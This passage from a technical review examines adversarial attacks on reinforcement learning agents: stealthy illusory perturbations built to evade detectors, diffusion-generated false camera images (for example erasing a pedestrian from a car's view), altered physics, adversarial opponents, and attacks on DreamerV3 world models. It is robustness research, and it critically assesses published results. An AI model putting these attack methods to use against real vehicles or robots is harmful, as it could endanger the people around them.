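| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The trained illusory attack did about two thirds as much damage as SA-RL in Pendulum and HalfCheetah, slightly more than two thirds in Hopper, and almost as much as SA-RL in CartPole. Detection rates for the perfect attack matched the false-alarm rates, as the theory predicts. In Hopper, the perfect attack reduced the victim's return by only 29%, so an undetectable attack isn't necessarily very harmful.

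An attack can also be detectable without doing much harm. In CartPole, at a budget of 0.05, an attack that looked for minimal perturbations left the victim with 485 of its 500 points, but the detector still detected it 87% of the time.

The trained attack's 0% alarm rate in HalfCheetah is suspiciously low. Normal episodes set off the alarm about 3% of the time, so 1,000 of them should produce around 30 alarms. An attack that produces none makes the observations look *less* anomalous than normal, and a defender who watched many episodes could notice that. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tuned κ in each task to this detector's sensitivity. Their results show that an attacker can evade a detector it has prepared for, but a different detector might do better.

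They also calculated a score that counts any detected episode as harmless. The illusory attack ranked highest on that score, and the earlier attacks fell to nearly zero. The score favors the defender, because even a late alarm counts in full. SA-RL brought the pole down in about nine steps, which leaves little time to respond.

Earlier attacks were also easy for people to notice. Ten university students watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and marked the clips where the system seemed different from an introductory video. They marked 81% of the clips attacked with SA-RL, 32% of the clips with an illusory attack and 34% of the clips with no attack.

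Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that the students couldn't tell illusory attacks from normal operation, but the study is too small to establish this. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, and a participant who flags a third of normal clips is poor at spotting attacks. The percentages for each task are multiples of 1/54, which fits nine participants judging six clips of each kind better than it fits ten participants. With so few answers, a real difference of about ten percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

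Detection matters more when the budget is large, because making the policy itself robust then helps less. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to observations to blunt an attack, improved performance under attack by 61% on average at a budget of 0.05 and by 15% at 0.2. Adversarial training achieved 10% and 8%, so it did little at either size. (The main text once gives the smaller budget as 0.02, but the results in the appendix are for 0.05.)

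### Perturbations that change slowly

A simpler way to make an attack more believable is to limit how fast the perturbation changes. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, use wind as an example. An ordinary budget lets an attacker blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next, which real wind hardly ever does. A temporally coupled attacker has to satisfy two limits,

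‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

Two perturbations within the budget can differ by at most 2ε, so the second limit has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε. In the experiments ε̄ was usually ε/5, so going from one extreme to the other takes ten steps. Shi and colleagues imposed a similar limit on their false tilt readings for the robot ANYmal.

The extra limit can only remove options from the attacker, so it can't make the best possible attack stronger. Liang and colleagues argue that it can still make a trained attack stronger, because the attacker has fewer options to search and steady pressure in one direction is harder to withstand than alternating pushes. They found that walking robots trained to resist ordinary worst-case perturbations tended to fall to one side under coupled ones. If a coupled attack does more damage than an uncoupled one with the same ε, the uncoupled attacker has not found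 its best attack.

A perturbation that changes smoothly over time can still produce an unbelievable observation. A position error that grows slowly implies a false speed, which contradicts the velocity reading unless the attacker alters that as well. A constant mask also counts as smooth, even if its pattern looks unnatural.

### Changing what an image means

Simulating a false world is much harder when the victim sees camera images, because the attacker has to generate each picture. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* introduces an attack called SHIFT that does this with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. The attacker trains the model on normal play to generate the next observation from the last four observations and actions. Left alone, it would produce something close to the truth,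 so the attacker steers it in two ways at each denoising step:

- The gradient of Q(s, π(s̃)) pushes the false image s̃ towards one that makes the victim choose an action with a low value in the true state s.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses clean images and rebuilds them, serves as a check on realism. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the attacker adjusts s̃ to reduce the rebuilding error.

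SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each image from the true history, while SHIFT-I generates it from the false history the victim has already seen, building up an imaginary sequence much like the one in an illusory attack. When a car approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk, SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian and SHIFT-I shows the car already past the crosswalk, so the car drives on in both cases.

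The diffusion model works against any victim in the same environment without retraining. The attacker still needs the victim's policy and action values to steer it, as well as the true state at every step.

The SHIFT paper argues that norm-bounded attacks have made some defences look better than they are. In its driving example, a PGD attack that may change every pixel by up to 15 grey levels covers the image in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they were, so a defence that removes the noise can recover the scene. The paper tests this in Freeway on DP-DQN, a defended agent that uses its own diffusion model to clean up its observations. With a budget of 15 grey levels, PGD and PA-AD each left the agent with a score of 29.0, and a temporally coupled version of PA-AD left it with 28.5. SHIFT-O reduced the score to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6.

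The argument applies to defended agents, since an ordinary DQN plays badly under perturbations of a single grey level that leave the meaning of the image intact. The argument also applies more to the l∞ norm than to norms in general, because an l1 budget lets an attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels, as Huang and colleagues did when their attack drew a false ball in Pong.

The next table gives average scores over ten runs with SHIFT active at every step. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scores 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the AirSim driving simulator. SA-DQN is trained to keep its output steady under small perturbations, and DMBP, like DP-DQN, is designed to reconstruct the true observation.

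| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

No defence worked well, and in Pong every agent lost heavily. SA-DQN in Freeway kept 57% of the ordinary agent's normal score, however, so the paper's headline figure, a loss of more than half the reward, doesn't hold everywhere. The reconstructing defences worked better against SHIFT-O than against SHIFT-I, probably because they rely on earlier observations, which SHIFT-I has also falsified.

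The paper also reports attacks on a quarter of the steps. On the other steps, SHIFT-O shows the victim the true observations, while SHIFT-I still replaces them to keep its imaginary sequence going, but without steering them towards harm. This explains why, at that rate, SHIFT-I lost little of its effectiveness in most tests, while SHIFT-O barely hurt most of the agents in the game Doom.

The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is weaker than the evidence that it does damage. Its images had a reconstruction error of about 1.0 in Freeway, compared with at least 3.4 for every other attack, but the error was measured with the same autoencoder that SHIFT uses to improve its images. To test consistency over time, the researchers measured how far brightness has to move across the picture to turn one false image into the next. A frozen picture would get a perfect result on this measure, even though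 it would be wrong for a moving road.

### What counts as realistic

These attacks meet different standards, and each leaves something for a defender to find.

| Standard | What has to look right | What can still reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | Each observation is close to the truth | Jumps from one observation to the next |
| Temporal coupling | The perturbation changes slowly | Sensors that contradict each other |
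| SHIFT-O | Each image is plausible and close to the truth | Objects that suddenly vanish |
| SHIFT-I | Each image could follow the false ones before it | A single true observation |
| Perfect illusory attack | Whole episodes have their normal frequencies | A sensor or reward that the attacker can't alter |

SHIFT defines an image as history-aligned if the valid state nearest to it has a nonzero probability of following the recent observations. An illusory attack must also reproduce the normal probabilities of the observations. In the one-step example, the attacker who always shows the wrong state uses only genuine states, so each observation is perfectly realistic by SHIFT's definition, but A appears twice as often as it should.

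The SHIFT paper also describes a trilemma: existing attacks can achieve only two of the three goals of changing the image's meaning, fitting the history and staying close to the true image. It presents this as a pattern in current methods and leaves open whether a better attack could achieve all three. Nothing rules this out in an environment with some randomness. If a traffic light might change at any moment, showing the wrong colour alters only a few pixels, fits everything the victim has seen and could still cause a crash.

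The standards can also rank the same attacks differently. Someone who compares the victim's camera image with the real road will see at once that SHIFT-I has moved the car past the crosswalk, but could easily miss a PGD perturbation of one grey level. A detector that has only the victim's observations may catch the PGD perturbation more easily than SHIFT-I.

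## What if the attacker changes the environment and not the observations?

When an attacker changes the environment, the victim's observations are still accurate, so its sensor readings don't conflict with each other. If a road has become slippery, a car's sensors still measure its position and speed correctly, but braking no longer has the effect it had during training.

Wu and colleagues also describe attackers who shape what agents learn by altering the environment during training. The attacks below all target trained agents.

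### Choosing the worst environment from a set

The standard formal model is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition rule p with a set 𝒫 of possible rules. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes it as a game. The agent picks a policy π, and an adversary, often called Nature, picks the rule from 𝒫 that gives π the lowest return. The rule then stays the same for the whole episode. The agent's aim is

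max over π of min over p in 𝒫 of R(π, p),

where R is the expected discounted return. An attacker who faces a trained victim solves only the inner problem, because π is already fixed.

Suppose the adversary may choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, from a set 𝒫(s, a). The victim's worst-case value is then

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

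The victim sees the true state s, so the attacker cannot change π(a | s), only what follows from each action. In the SA-MDP, by contrast, the attacker can change the action probabilities but not what follows from each action. A change in the dynamics can therefore ruin the performance of even the coin-tossing agent, which no false observation could harm.

The agent can also learn from its observations, because they are true. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The adversary decides beforehand which action leads to which state. A policy that looks only at the current state can do no better than choose at random with equal probability every time, which earns 24.9 when γ = 0.99. An agent with memory chooses at random once, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on, earning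 49.3 out of a possible 49.7. Many victims in attack experiments have little or no memory, so they cannot adapt in this way. Schott and colleagues note that recurrent networks, which have memory, can detect changes in the dynamics.

Researchers call an adversary rectangular if it chooses the transitions separately for every state and action. Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute, because the worst-case value is the only solution of the equation above and repeated sweeps converge to it, as *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. But it also allows impossible worlds, such as one where the same stretch of road is slippery when the car brakes and dry when it accelerates. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) objects that assuming rectangularity is very conservative when all the transitions depend on a few common factors, such as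 the weather.

Linking the transitions makes the adversary more realistic but can make the worst case very hard to find. For a general set 𝒫, deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses an agent that moves around a network of points and earns a reward only at its starting point. The adversary tries to keep the agent away for as long as possible, and does best by sending it on a tour that visits every other point once before returning. Finding such a tour is NP-hard. With false observations, by contrast, an attacker can compute an optimal attack on a fixed victim in polynomial time.

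### Changing masses and road surfaces

Xiao and colleagues searched for altered physics that would make a victim fail in a particular way, such as a Hopper that turns over or a car that leaves the road and hits an obstacle. The attacker picks a target state s* and looks for dynamics M′ that bring the victim as close to it as possible after t steps:

M′ = argmin ‖s* − E[sₜ]‖.

Each target came from a run under abnormal dynamics, so the researchers knew that some change in the physics could lead there.

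The attacker is a reinforcement learning agent trained with DDPG. It proposes a change to the parameters, lets the victim run, and receives a reward of 1 divided by the remaining distance to the target. It must be able to run the victim, but doesn't need access to its weights. The baseline is a random search, which doesn't learn from its results. Both can change the parameters by at most 10%. The table shows the final distance to the target, so lower is better for the attacker.

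| Environment | What the attacker changes | Random search | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 32 values for body mass and inertia | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper | 20 values for body mass and inertia | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| TORCS | 10 values for road friction and bumps | 25.02 | 22.75 |

Xiao and colleagues call the learned search very effective, but only the Hopper result clearly supports this. The learned search brought the victim 27% closer to the target than random search did on HalfCheetah, and only 9% closer in TORCS. These smaller gains may be partly due to the reward, which barely changes when the victim is far from the target. In TORCS, reducing the distance from 25.02 to 22.75 raises the reward only from 0.040 to 0.044, while on Hopper the reward rises from 0.53 to 588. The comparison also lacks a figure for the unaltered environment, so it is unclear how much closer the victims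 came than they would have without the attack.

Xiao and colleagues consider attacks on the dynamics a more realistic danger than attacks on observations or actions, because the attacker needs no access to the agent's software. This is plausible for a road surface, but less so for an attack that adjusts 20 of a robot's values separately, since strapping a weight to a real robot changes its mass and inertia together. Like SA-RL, the search needs many runs of the victim, which in practice means using a simulator, and the attack it finds may not work on the real machine.

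Researchers also vary physical parameters without an attacker. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, tests agents on Hopper and HalfCheetah under different body masses, ground friction and gravity. Such tests, like the random pushes Shi and colleagues tried on a walking controller, can miss a harmful combination that a search would find.

### Forces and altered actions

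*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) treats changes in physical parameters as extra forces. If a motor pushes a body of mass m with force F and the mass rises by 10%, the acceleration falls from F/m to F/(1.1m). An opposing force of about 0.09F would reduce the original body's acceleration by the same amount.

Their adversary is a second network that observes the state at every step and applies forces to fixed points on the robot. On Hopper it pushes the foot, on Walker2d both feet, and on HalfCheetah the torso and both feet. Its reward is the negative of the victim's. Pinto and colleagues used it mainly to train more robust agents, but they also attacked fully trained agents by freezing them and training a new adversary against them.

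The adversary learned to plan. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to go even faster to stay underneath, and might run out of track. A push in the opposite direction would have done less harm, because the agent could have slowed down. On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally while the robot was in the air, and upwards while the foot was on the ground to reduce the robot's grip.

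A force adversary can time its pushes, unlike a fixed change in mass or friction, but it can push only at the chosen points. A force on Hopper's foot, for example, cannot fully imitate a heavier torso, which is one of the changes Pinto and colleagues used to test their agents. Forces therefore only approximate altered parameters in these experiments.

An attacker can also alter the victim's actions. Xiao and colleagues trained a network to shift the victim's Q-values so that the victim chose different actions. The attack worked in Atari games, TORCS and on simulated robots, and it did more damage when larger shifts were allowed.

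Schott and colleagues point out that action attacks are narrower than other attacks on the dynamics. A tampered steering command can turn the wheels too far, but it can't make the road slippery. Pinto and colleagues compare an adversary with the same controls as the agent to a driving instructor fighting a student for control of a dual-control car. They preferred an adversary that applies forces, because it can do things the agent can't. However, better perception doesn't protect an agent against tampered commands.

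The timing of a change also matters. In an example from Schott and colleagues, a car decides to change lanes. If the attacker moves the surrounding traffic between the decision and the manoeuvre, the car acts on outdated information. This is close to an observation attack, even though the attacker has not tampered with the sensors. If the traffic moves after the manoeuvre, the car sees the new situation before it decides again.

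### Objects left in the kitchen

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes a much more restricted attacker. It may change the environment only once, before the episode starts, and only into a state that could arise in normal operation. The paper tests this attacker in Overcooked, a game in which two characters put onions in a pot, cook soup and serve it. One agent controlled both characters, and episodes normally started with empty counters and pots. Before an episode, the attacker could make up to three changes, each placing an onion or a dish on a reachable counter, or onions in an empty pot.

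To choose the objects, the attacker uses the victim's weights and recordings of undisturbed games. It estimates how far a change would lower the probability of the agent's usual action a* at each recorded step, and adds up the results:

J = Σ ∇π(a* | s) · (s₀ − ŝ₀),

where s₀ is the normal starting state and ŝ₀ the altered one. The estimate is linear, so the attacker can score each object separately and combine the most harmful ones. The method resembles the averaged-gradient masks of Xiao and colleagues, since the same change appears in every observation. Here, though, the change must be a real onion or dish. The attacker also leaves out objects that often appear in those places during normal play, because unfamiliar situations seem more likely to cause failure.

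The table gives average scores for agents trained by self-play, after extra training that included no defence. Each row is a different kitchen layout.

| Layout | No change | Random objects | Chosen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 | 88 | 37 |
| Cross | 400 | 36 | 5 |
| Double Rings | 325 | 54 | 39 |
| Double Counters | 305 | 30 | 9 |
| Matrix | 321 | 47 | 11 |
| Clear Div. | 550 | 24 | 5 |

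The attack nearly always reduced the agents to a small fraction of their normal score, but the agents were so brittle that randomly placed objects alone removed between 74% and 96% of it. Agents trained with a variety of partners did better in Coordination Ring, where random objects lowered their score by only 36%, but they lost at least 80% in every other layout.

### Attacking through another player

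If the victim shares its environment with other agents, an attacker can control one of them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to beat victims with fixed policies in games between simulated robots. The opponent follows the rules of the game, and the victim sees it accurately. The opponent's behaviour is part of the victim's environment, so replacing a normal opponent with a hostile one changes the dynamics the victim faces.

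Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker again faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Gleave and colleagues solved it with PPO, without access to the victim's weights. The adversary received a positive reward for winning and a negative reward for losing or drawing. They trained it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims were trained for.

In You Shall Not Pass, the victim is a runner that has to get past a blocker and cross a line. A normal blocker beat the victim in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86%. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the victim fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone doesn't explain the adversary's success.

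To test whether the victim was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the victim's observations with a constant value typical of the start of a game. They left the victim's network unchanged.

| Victim | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | At most 1% |

Hiding the opponent from the victim, or "masking" it, made the victim worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable by the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the victim observed, even though the observations were accurate. The pattern was similar in the other games. Gleave compares the result to rock-paper-scissors because the adversary beats the normal victim, the normal victim does better than the masked victim against ordinary opponents, and the masked victim beats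 the adversary.

The rules of the game limit what such an attacker can do. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down and instead learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

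Attacks worked much less well in a version with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim observes only 15 numbers for its opponent's joint positions, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, but it won by lying down and tripping the runner rather than by exploiting the runner's perception, as the first had done.

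### A flaw in the agent or a harder task?

These attackers don't need to tamper with the victim's sensors, though action attacks require access to its controls. However, they can only make changes that physics or the rules allow, and good attacks are harder to find. An attacker who has the victim's weights can directly compute how a pixel affects the next action. But the effect of friction on where a car ends up depends on every step along the way, so Xiao, Pinto, Gleave and their colleagues all had to learn from repeated runs. Wang and Liu avoid most of these runs by assuming that the objects do not otherwise alter the course of the game.

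A drop in return is also harder to interpret. If p is the normal dynamics, p′ the altered dynamics and R*(p′) the best return that any policy could earn under p′, the victim's loss has two parts:

R(π, p) − R(π, p′) = [R(π, p) − R*(p′)] + [R*(p′) − R(π, p′)].

The first bracket measures how far the victim's usual return exceeds the best return any policy can get in the changed environment. The second is the part of the drop in return that a better policy could have avoided.

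In the kitchen experiments, Wang and Liu retrained the self-play agents on a mixture of normal and altered kitchens. With random objects present, the retrained agents recovered between 50% and 72% of what the original agents had lost, depending on the layout, so at least half of that loss was avoidable. The masked runner is even clearer evidence of a flaw, because it had the same body and network as the unmasked runner but beat the adversary 99% of the time with less information.

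Other attacks can make success impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker corrupts the dynamics strongly enough there, the agent can't get across, however much it trains. A good policy should take another route if there is one. Pinto and colleagues likewise warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing its task.

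Even the second bracket can be an unfair measure of the victim, because R*(p′) comes from a policy that suits the altered environment from the start. An agent driving a car onto unexpected ice may leave the road before it can learn that the brakes work differently.

Xiao and colleagues made a Hopper turn over by changing its mass and inertia by at most 10%. Those changes sound small enough for a better controller to handle, but whether one could keep the robot upright is unknown. Testing this would require training a new agent on the altered robot.

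## Which attacks do most damage to the same agent?

Damage figures from different studies are hard to compare because each study attacks its own agents with its own budget. In August 2026, *CIVA* compared six attacks on the same agents with the same budget, ε = 24/255 per pixel. Five are versions of existing attacks, and the sixth is the paper's own method, also called CIVA.

The attacks target DreamerV3, an agent built around a world model, which is a network that learns to predict how the environment will change. At each step, the agent receives one 64 × 64 colour image and combines it with a recurrent state, a set of numbers carried over from earlier steps. An actor network uses this state to choose the action, and a critic uses it to estimate the return.

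### Six attacks on three tasks

The researchers trained one agent for each task. In Walker, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for walking. Crafter is a survival game that rewards each new achievement. The table shows how much of its normal return each agent lost when attacked.

| Attack | Walker | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal action difference | 1.84% | 66.67% | 19.80% |
| Universal mask | 23.25% | 14.29% | 29.70% |
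| PA-AD | 17.38% | 19.05% | 19.80% |
| Illusory | 16.50% | 23.81% | 19.80% |
| DAPGD | 18.79% | 9.52% | 9.90% |
| CIVA | 26.07% | 85.71% | 29.70% |

CIVA did the most damage on Walker and Pong and tied with the universal mask on Crafter. The five older attacks ranked in almost exactly the opposite order on Pong as on Walker. Of these five, the universal mask and DAPGD did the most damage on Walker and the least on Pong, while maximal action difference went from last to first.

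The largest possible percentage loss differs between the two tasks. The attacks on the robot began at step 200 of 1,000, when a robot that earns reward at a steady rate would already have about 190 of its usual 952 points. Even an attack that stopped it completely could then remove only about 80% of the return. CIVA removed 248 points, about a third of the reward still available. In Pong, a loss of 100% means a draw and 200% means losing by 21 points. CIVA cut the victim's winning margin from 21 points to 3. The ten-step attack that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2020 lowered an ordinary DQN's score from 21 to −21 with one twenty-fourth of CIVA's budget.

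The CIVA paper suggests that the mask did poorly in Pong because its pattern never changes. That can't be the whole reason, since Tekgul and Marchal's fixed masks reduced a DQN to −21 in Pong with about a tenth of this budget.

### Why memory might weaken an attack

A recurrent state mixes each new image with the effects of earlier ones. Suppose the state is a single number h that follows

hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ,

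where x is the input. If an attacker adds the same δ to every input, the error in h builds up to 10δ. If the attacker alternates between +δ and −δ, the error settles at about 0.53δ. With random signs it is typically about 2.3δ. Changes that have nothing to do with each other partly cancel, and the CIVA researchers call this recurrent dilution. They argue that it weakens attacks that treat each frame separately.

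By the same arithmetic, memory can make a consistent attack stronger. Frame-by-frame attacks can also be consistent, because neighbouring frames look alike and may have similar gradients.

The researchers did not test dilution by attacking a comparable agent without memory. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* makes this comparison for robots trained with PPO, with and without an LSTM, a network that remembers earlier inputs. Under the strongest of six types of attack, the agents with memory did slightly better on Hopper (784 against 636), Walker2d (1,259 against 1,086) and Ant (−513 against −872), and worse on HalfCheetah (−886 against −660). Without an attack, all eight agents scored more than 2,700, so memory alone gave little protection. But the attacks included learned ones, which could find perturbations that add up over time, so memory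 might still dilute less coordinated attacks.

### How CIVA works

CIVA looks for a small set of image patterns that it can reuse from frame to frame. The attacker first lets the frozen victim play undisturbed. At each of 600 frames, the attacker takes eight gradient steps over all 12,288 pixel values to lower the critic's estimate of the return. DreamerV3's critic gives a probability to each of a series of values, numbered from lowest to highest, so the attacker lowers the average number,

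v(o) = Σ k p(k | o),

where p(k | o) is the probability of the k-th value given the image o.

The attacker then stacks the 600 perturbations as the rows of a matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This finds the pattern that accounts for the largest share of the perturbations' total squared size, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The attacker keeps the first 32 patterns, which together account for more than 95% of the total. The researchers argue that so few are enough because every perturbation comes from the same critic and image-processing network, and because the images change slowly.

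During the attack, each perturbation is a weighted sum of these patterns, δ = Vα, where V holds the 32 patterns and α their weights. At every frame the attacker starts from the previous weights, takes eight gradient steps to lower v, and keeps the perturbation within the budget. The last step smooths the new weights α* over time:

αₜ = 0.75αₜ₋₁ + 0.25α*ₜ.

If the best weights suddenly change, the perturbation covers about three quarters of the distance in five frames.

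The researchers report that optimizing CIVA's 32 weights takes roughly a tenth as long per frame as searching over all pixels, and they credit the smaller number of variables. That explanation is doubtful because CIVA still computes a gradient for every pixel before converting it into a gradient for the weights, and computing the pixel gradient is usually the slowest step.

### Where the advantage comes from

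The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time on Walker. The last column gives the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next.

| Version | Return lost | Change per pixel, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Full CIVA | 26.07% | 0.65 |
| 32 random directions | 6.90% | 0.84 |
| All pixels, no smoothing | 12.61% | 3.24 |
| 32 directions, no smoothing | 26.84% | 1.75 |
| Reward predictor in place of the critic | 4.84% | 0.54 |

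Restricting the search to 32 directions helps only if they are well chosen, since random directions did little damage. Using the critic also matters, because an attack built instead on DreamerV3's prediction of its immediate reward did the least damage of all. Smoothing makes the perturbation flicker less but does not increase the damage.

The all-pixel version also lacks smoothing, so the fair comparison is with the unsmoothed version of CIVA, 12.61% against 26.84%. CIVA's advantage is odd because an attacker who can change every pixel could choose any perturbation that CIVA chooses. With a perfect search, that attacker would lower the critic's estimate at least as far in every frame. The advantage must come from effects that build up across frames, from a better search, or from the critic's estimate not accurately measuring harm.

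Consistent patterns may well push the recurrent state steadily in one direction, as the researchers believe. But CIVA also carries its weights over from frame to frame, so its search in effect continues for the whole episode, whereas ordinary PGD restarts at each frame. CIVA also takes smaller steps: by the published formulas, one step changes a typical pixel by about 0.3 grey levels, compared with 6 in the all-pixel search. Testing an all-pixel attack that carried its perturbation forward in small steps would show how much of the gain comes from the patterns themselves.

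### Changed actions and lost return

Several attacks try to change the policy's output as much as possible, assuming that bigger changes do more harm. The CIVA researchers measured the change as the average KL divergence between the action distributions for clean and attacked images. On Walker, PA-AD caused the largest change (1.35) and reduced the victim's return by 17.38%, while CIVA caused a smaller change (1.13) and reduced it by 26.07%. In Crafter, DAPGD caused the largest change (1.96) but did the least damage. The two most damaging attacks there, CIVA and the universal mask, caused the smallest changes (0.33 and 0.31). KL divergence predicted damage better in Pong, where CIVA ranked first and maximal action difference second for both change and damage.

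In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between how often an attack changed DreamerV3's actions and how much it reduced the agent's return. When the task was to make a robot stand, one attack changed 92% of the actions but reduced the return by only 15%. In Pong, an attack changed only 32% of the actions, but the agent lost by about as much as it normally won by.

### How fair is the comparison?

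Tuning can matter more than the type of attack. Guo and colleagues built a system that automatically searches for the best attack type, budget, number of steps and other settings. On the same Walker task, it found a frame-by-frame attack that removed 44.7% of DreamerV3's return at ε = 10/255, while a random search through the same settings ended with an attack that removed 3.4%. CIVA removed 26% with more than twice the budget. The two studies trained separate agents, and CIVA left the first 200 steps alone, but the result shows that a well-tuned frame-by-frame attack can seriously harm this kind of agent despite its memory.

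The CIVA researchers adapted the five older attacks themselves, and their descriptions leave out important parts of the originals:

- Their PA-AD has no separate director and actor. It trains one network to output the perturbation directly, like SA-RL, which did little damage on Atari images.
- Their illusory attack optimises each frame separately, with a penalty for implausible images, and doesn't train over whole episodes. (As printed, its formula would also steer the victim towards better actions, which is presumably a sign error.)
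- Maximal action difference and DAPGD start from the unaltered image, without the random noise that the original versions add to escape its zero gradient.

Maximal action difference and DAPGD evidently did move, perhaps because DreamerV3 draws part of its state at random. Still, on Walker, maximal action difference changed the action distribution less than any other attack, although it is designed to maximise that change. This may be because it left the robot in familiar states, where the policy is steadier, but a poor implementation is at least as likely. The two attacks also have closely related goals, yet DAPGD did ten times as much damage on Walker, and maximal action difference did seven times as much in Pong.

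Each figure comes from five episodes, one per random seed, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied. CIVA's lead over the universal mask on Walker is 27 points, less than 3% of the normal return, and could easily be chance. The gap between CIVA's patterns and random directions is much larger and less likely to be chance. All six Pong scores are whole numbers, but an average of five whole-number scores is whole only about one time in five. Six in a row would be very unlikely unless the episodes barely varied, so the researchers may have rounded the scores or used fewer episodes.

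*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* evaluates agents more rigorously. For the main comparison of agents, the researchers trained 21 agents per method, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes under the most damaging of hundreds of attackers. The results therefore depend less on one unusual agent or one badly tuned attack.

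Even a perfectly run comparison of lost return would leave out differences in the attacks' goals and requirements. Illusory attacks are designed to be stealthy and universal masks to be fast, while CIVA needs the victim's critic at every frame.

### Which parts of a world model fail?

*ARB4WM*, a benchmark from June 2026, covers more agents and tasks. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four Dreamer-type agents on ten robotic manipulation tasks from MetaWorld and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 20 runs for each result. They used a simple search method, either one FGSM step or ten PGD steps, and varied what the attacker was trying to disrupt.

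The middle columns of the table give scores for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents on average. A score of 1 would mean perfect performance at every budget tested. The last column counts the combinations of agent and task, across all four agents, in which each goal did the most damage.

| Attacker's goal | MetaWorld | Control Suite | Most damaging, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 0.873 | 0.819 | – |
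| Change the action distribution | 0.587 | 0.351 | 12 |
| Make the actions more random | 0.468 | 0.381 | 28 |
| Lower the critic's estimate | 0.497 | 0.350 | 32 |
| Move the recurrent state from its normal value | 0.597 | 0.391 | 4 |
| Make the image conflict with the model's prediction | 0.651 | 0.421 | 4 |

All five goals did far more damage than random noise. The two that target the world model, in the last two rows, were rarely the most damaging, though they were not far behind on the Control Suite. The table probably understates the damage from two goals, changing the action distribution and moving the recurrent state, because its scores average the one-step and ten-step attacks. Both goals have a zero gradient at the unaltered image, so a single FGSM step from there has almost no gradient to follow.

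Attacks on the critic do their damage by altering the recurrent state, which the actor and critic both take as input. A frozen Dreamer agent's actor chooses actions from this state without using the critic, so a low estimate from the critic is harmless in itself. The shared state may also explain why lowering the critic's estimate works better here than it did against PPO. The counts are better evidence of which goals make attacks effective than of which component is weakest.

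Perturbations with either of the same two goals, lowering the critic's estimate or making actions more random, also transferred best between agents on the one task where Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested this. Perturbations computed on the Dreamer-InfoNCE agent cut the other agents' average scores to about 24% of the maximum, compared with about 45% for those computed on the original Dreamer.

On four of the Control Suite tasks, the benchmark also varied the timing of the attacks. R2-Dreamer scored 0.44 when the attacker lowered the critic's estimate at every frame. It scored 0.68 when the attacker did this every second frame, 0.89 every fourth and 0.94 every sixth, the last being close to its score under random noise. Attacks on the first half of an episode did more damage than those on the second half, with scores of 0.68 and 0.74. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that clean images help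 the agent correct its recurrent state, and that early errors stay in its memory.

Both results could also occur without memory. An agent that sees only the current image acts normally again as soon as that image is clean, and a robot that falls early has to get up even if it has no memory. An experiment could isolate the effect of memory by stopping an attack halfway through, replacing the agent's recurrent state with the one it would have had from clean images, and measuring how much faster the agent recovers than without the replacement.

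## Does protection against one kind of attack carry over to the others?

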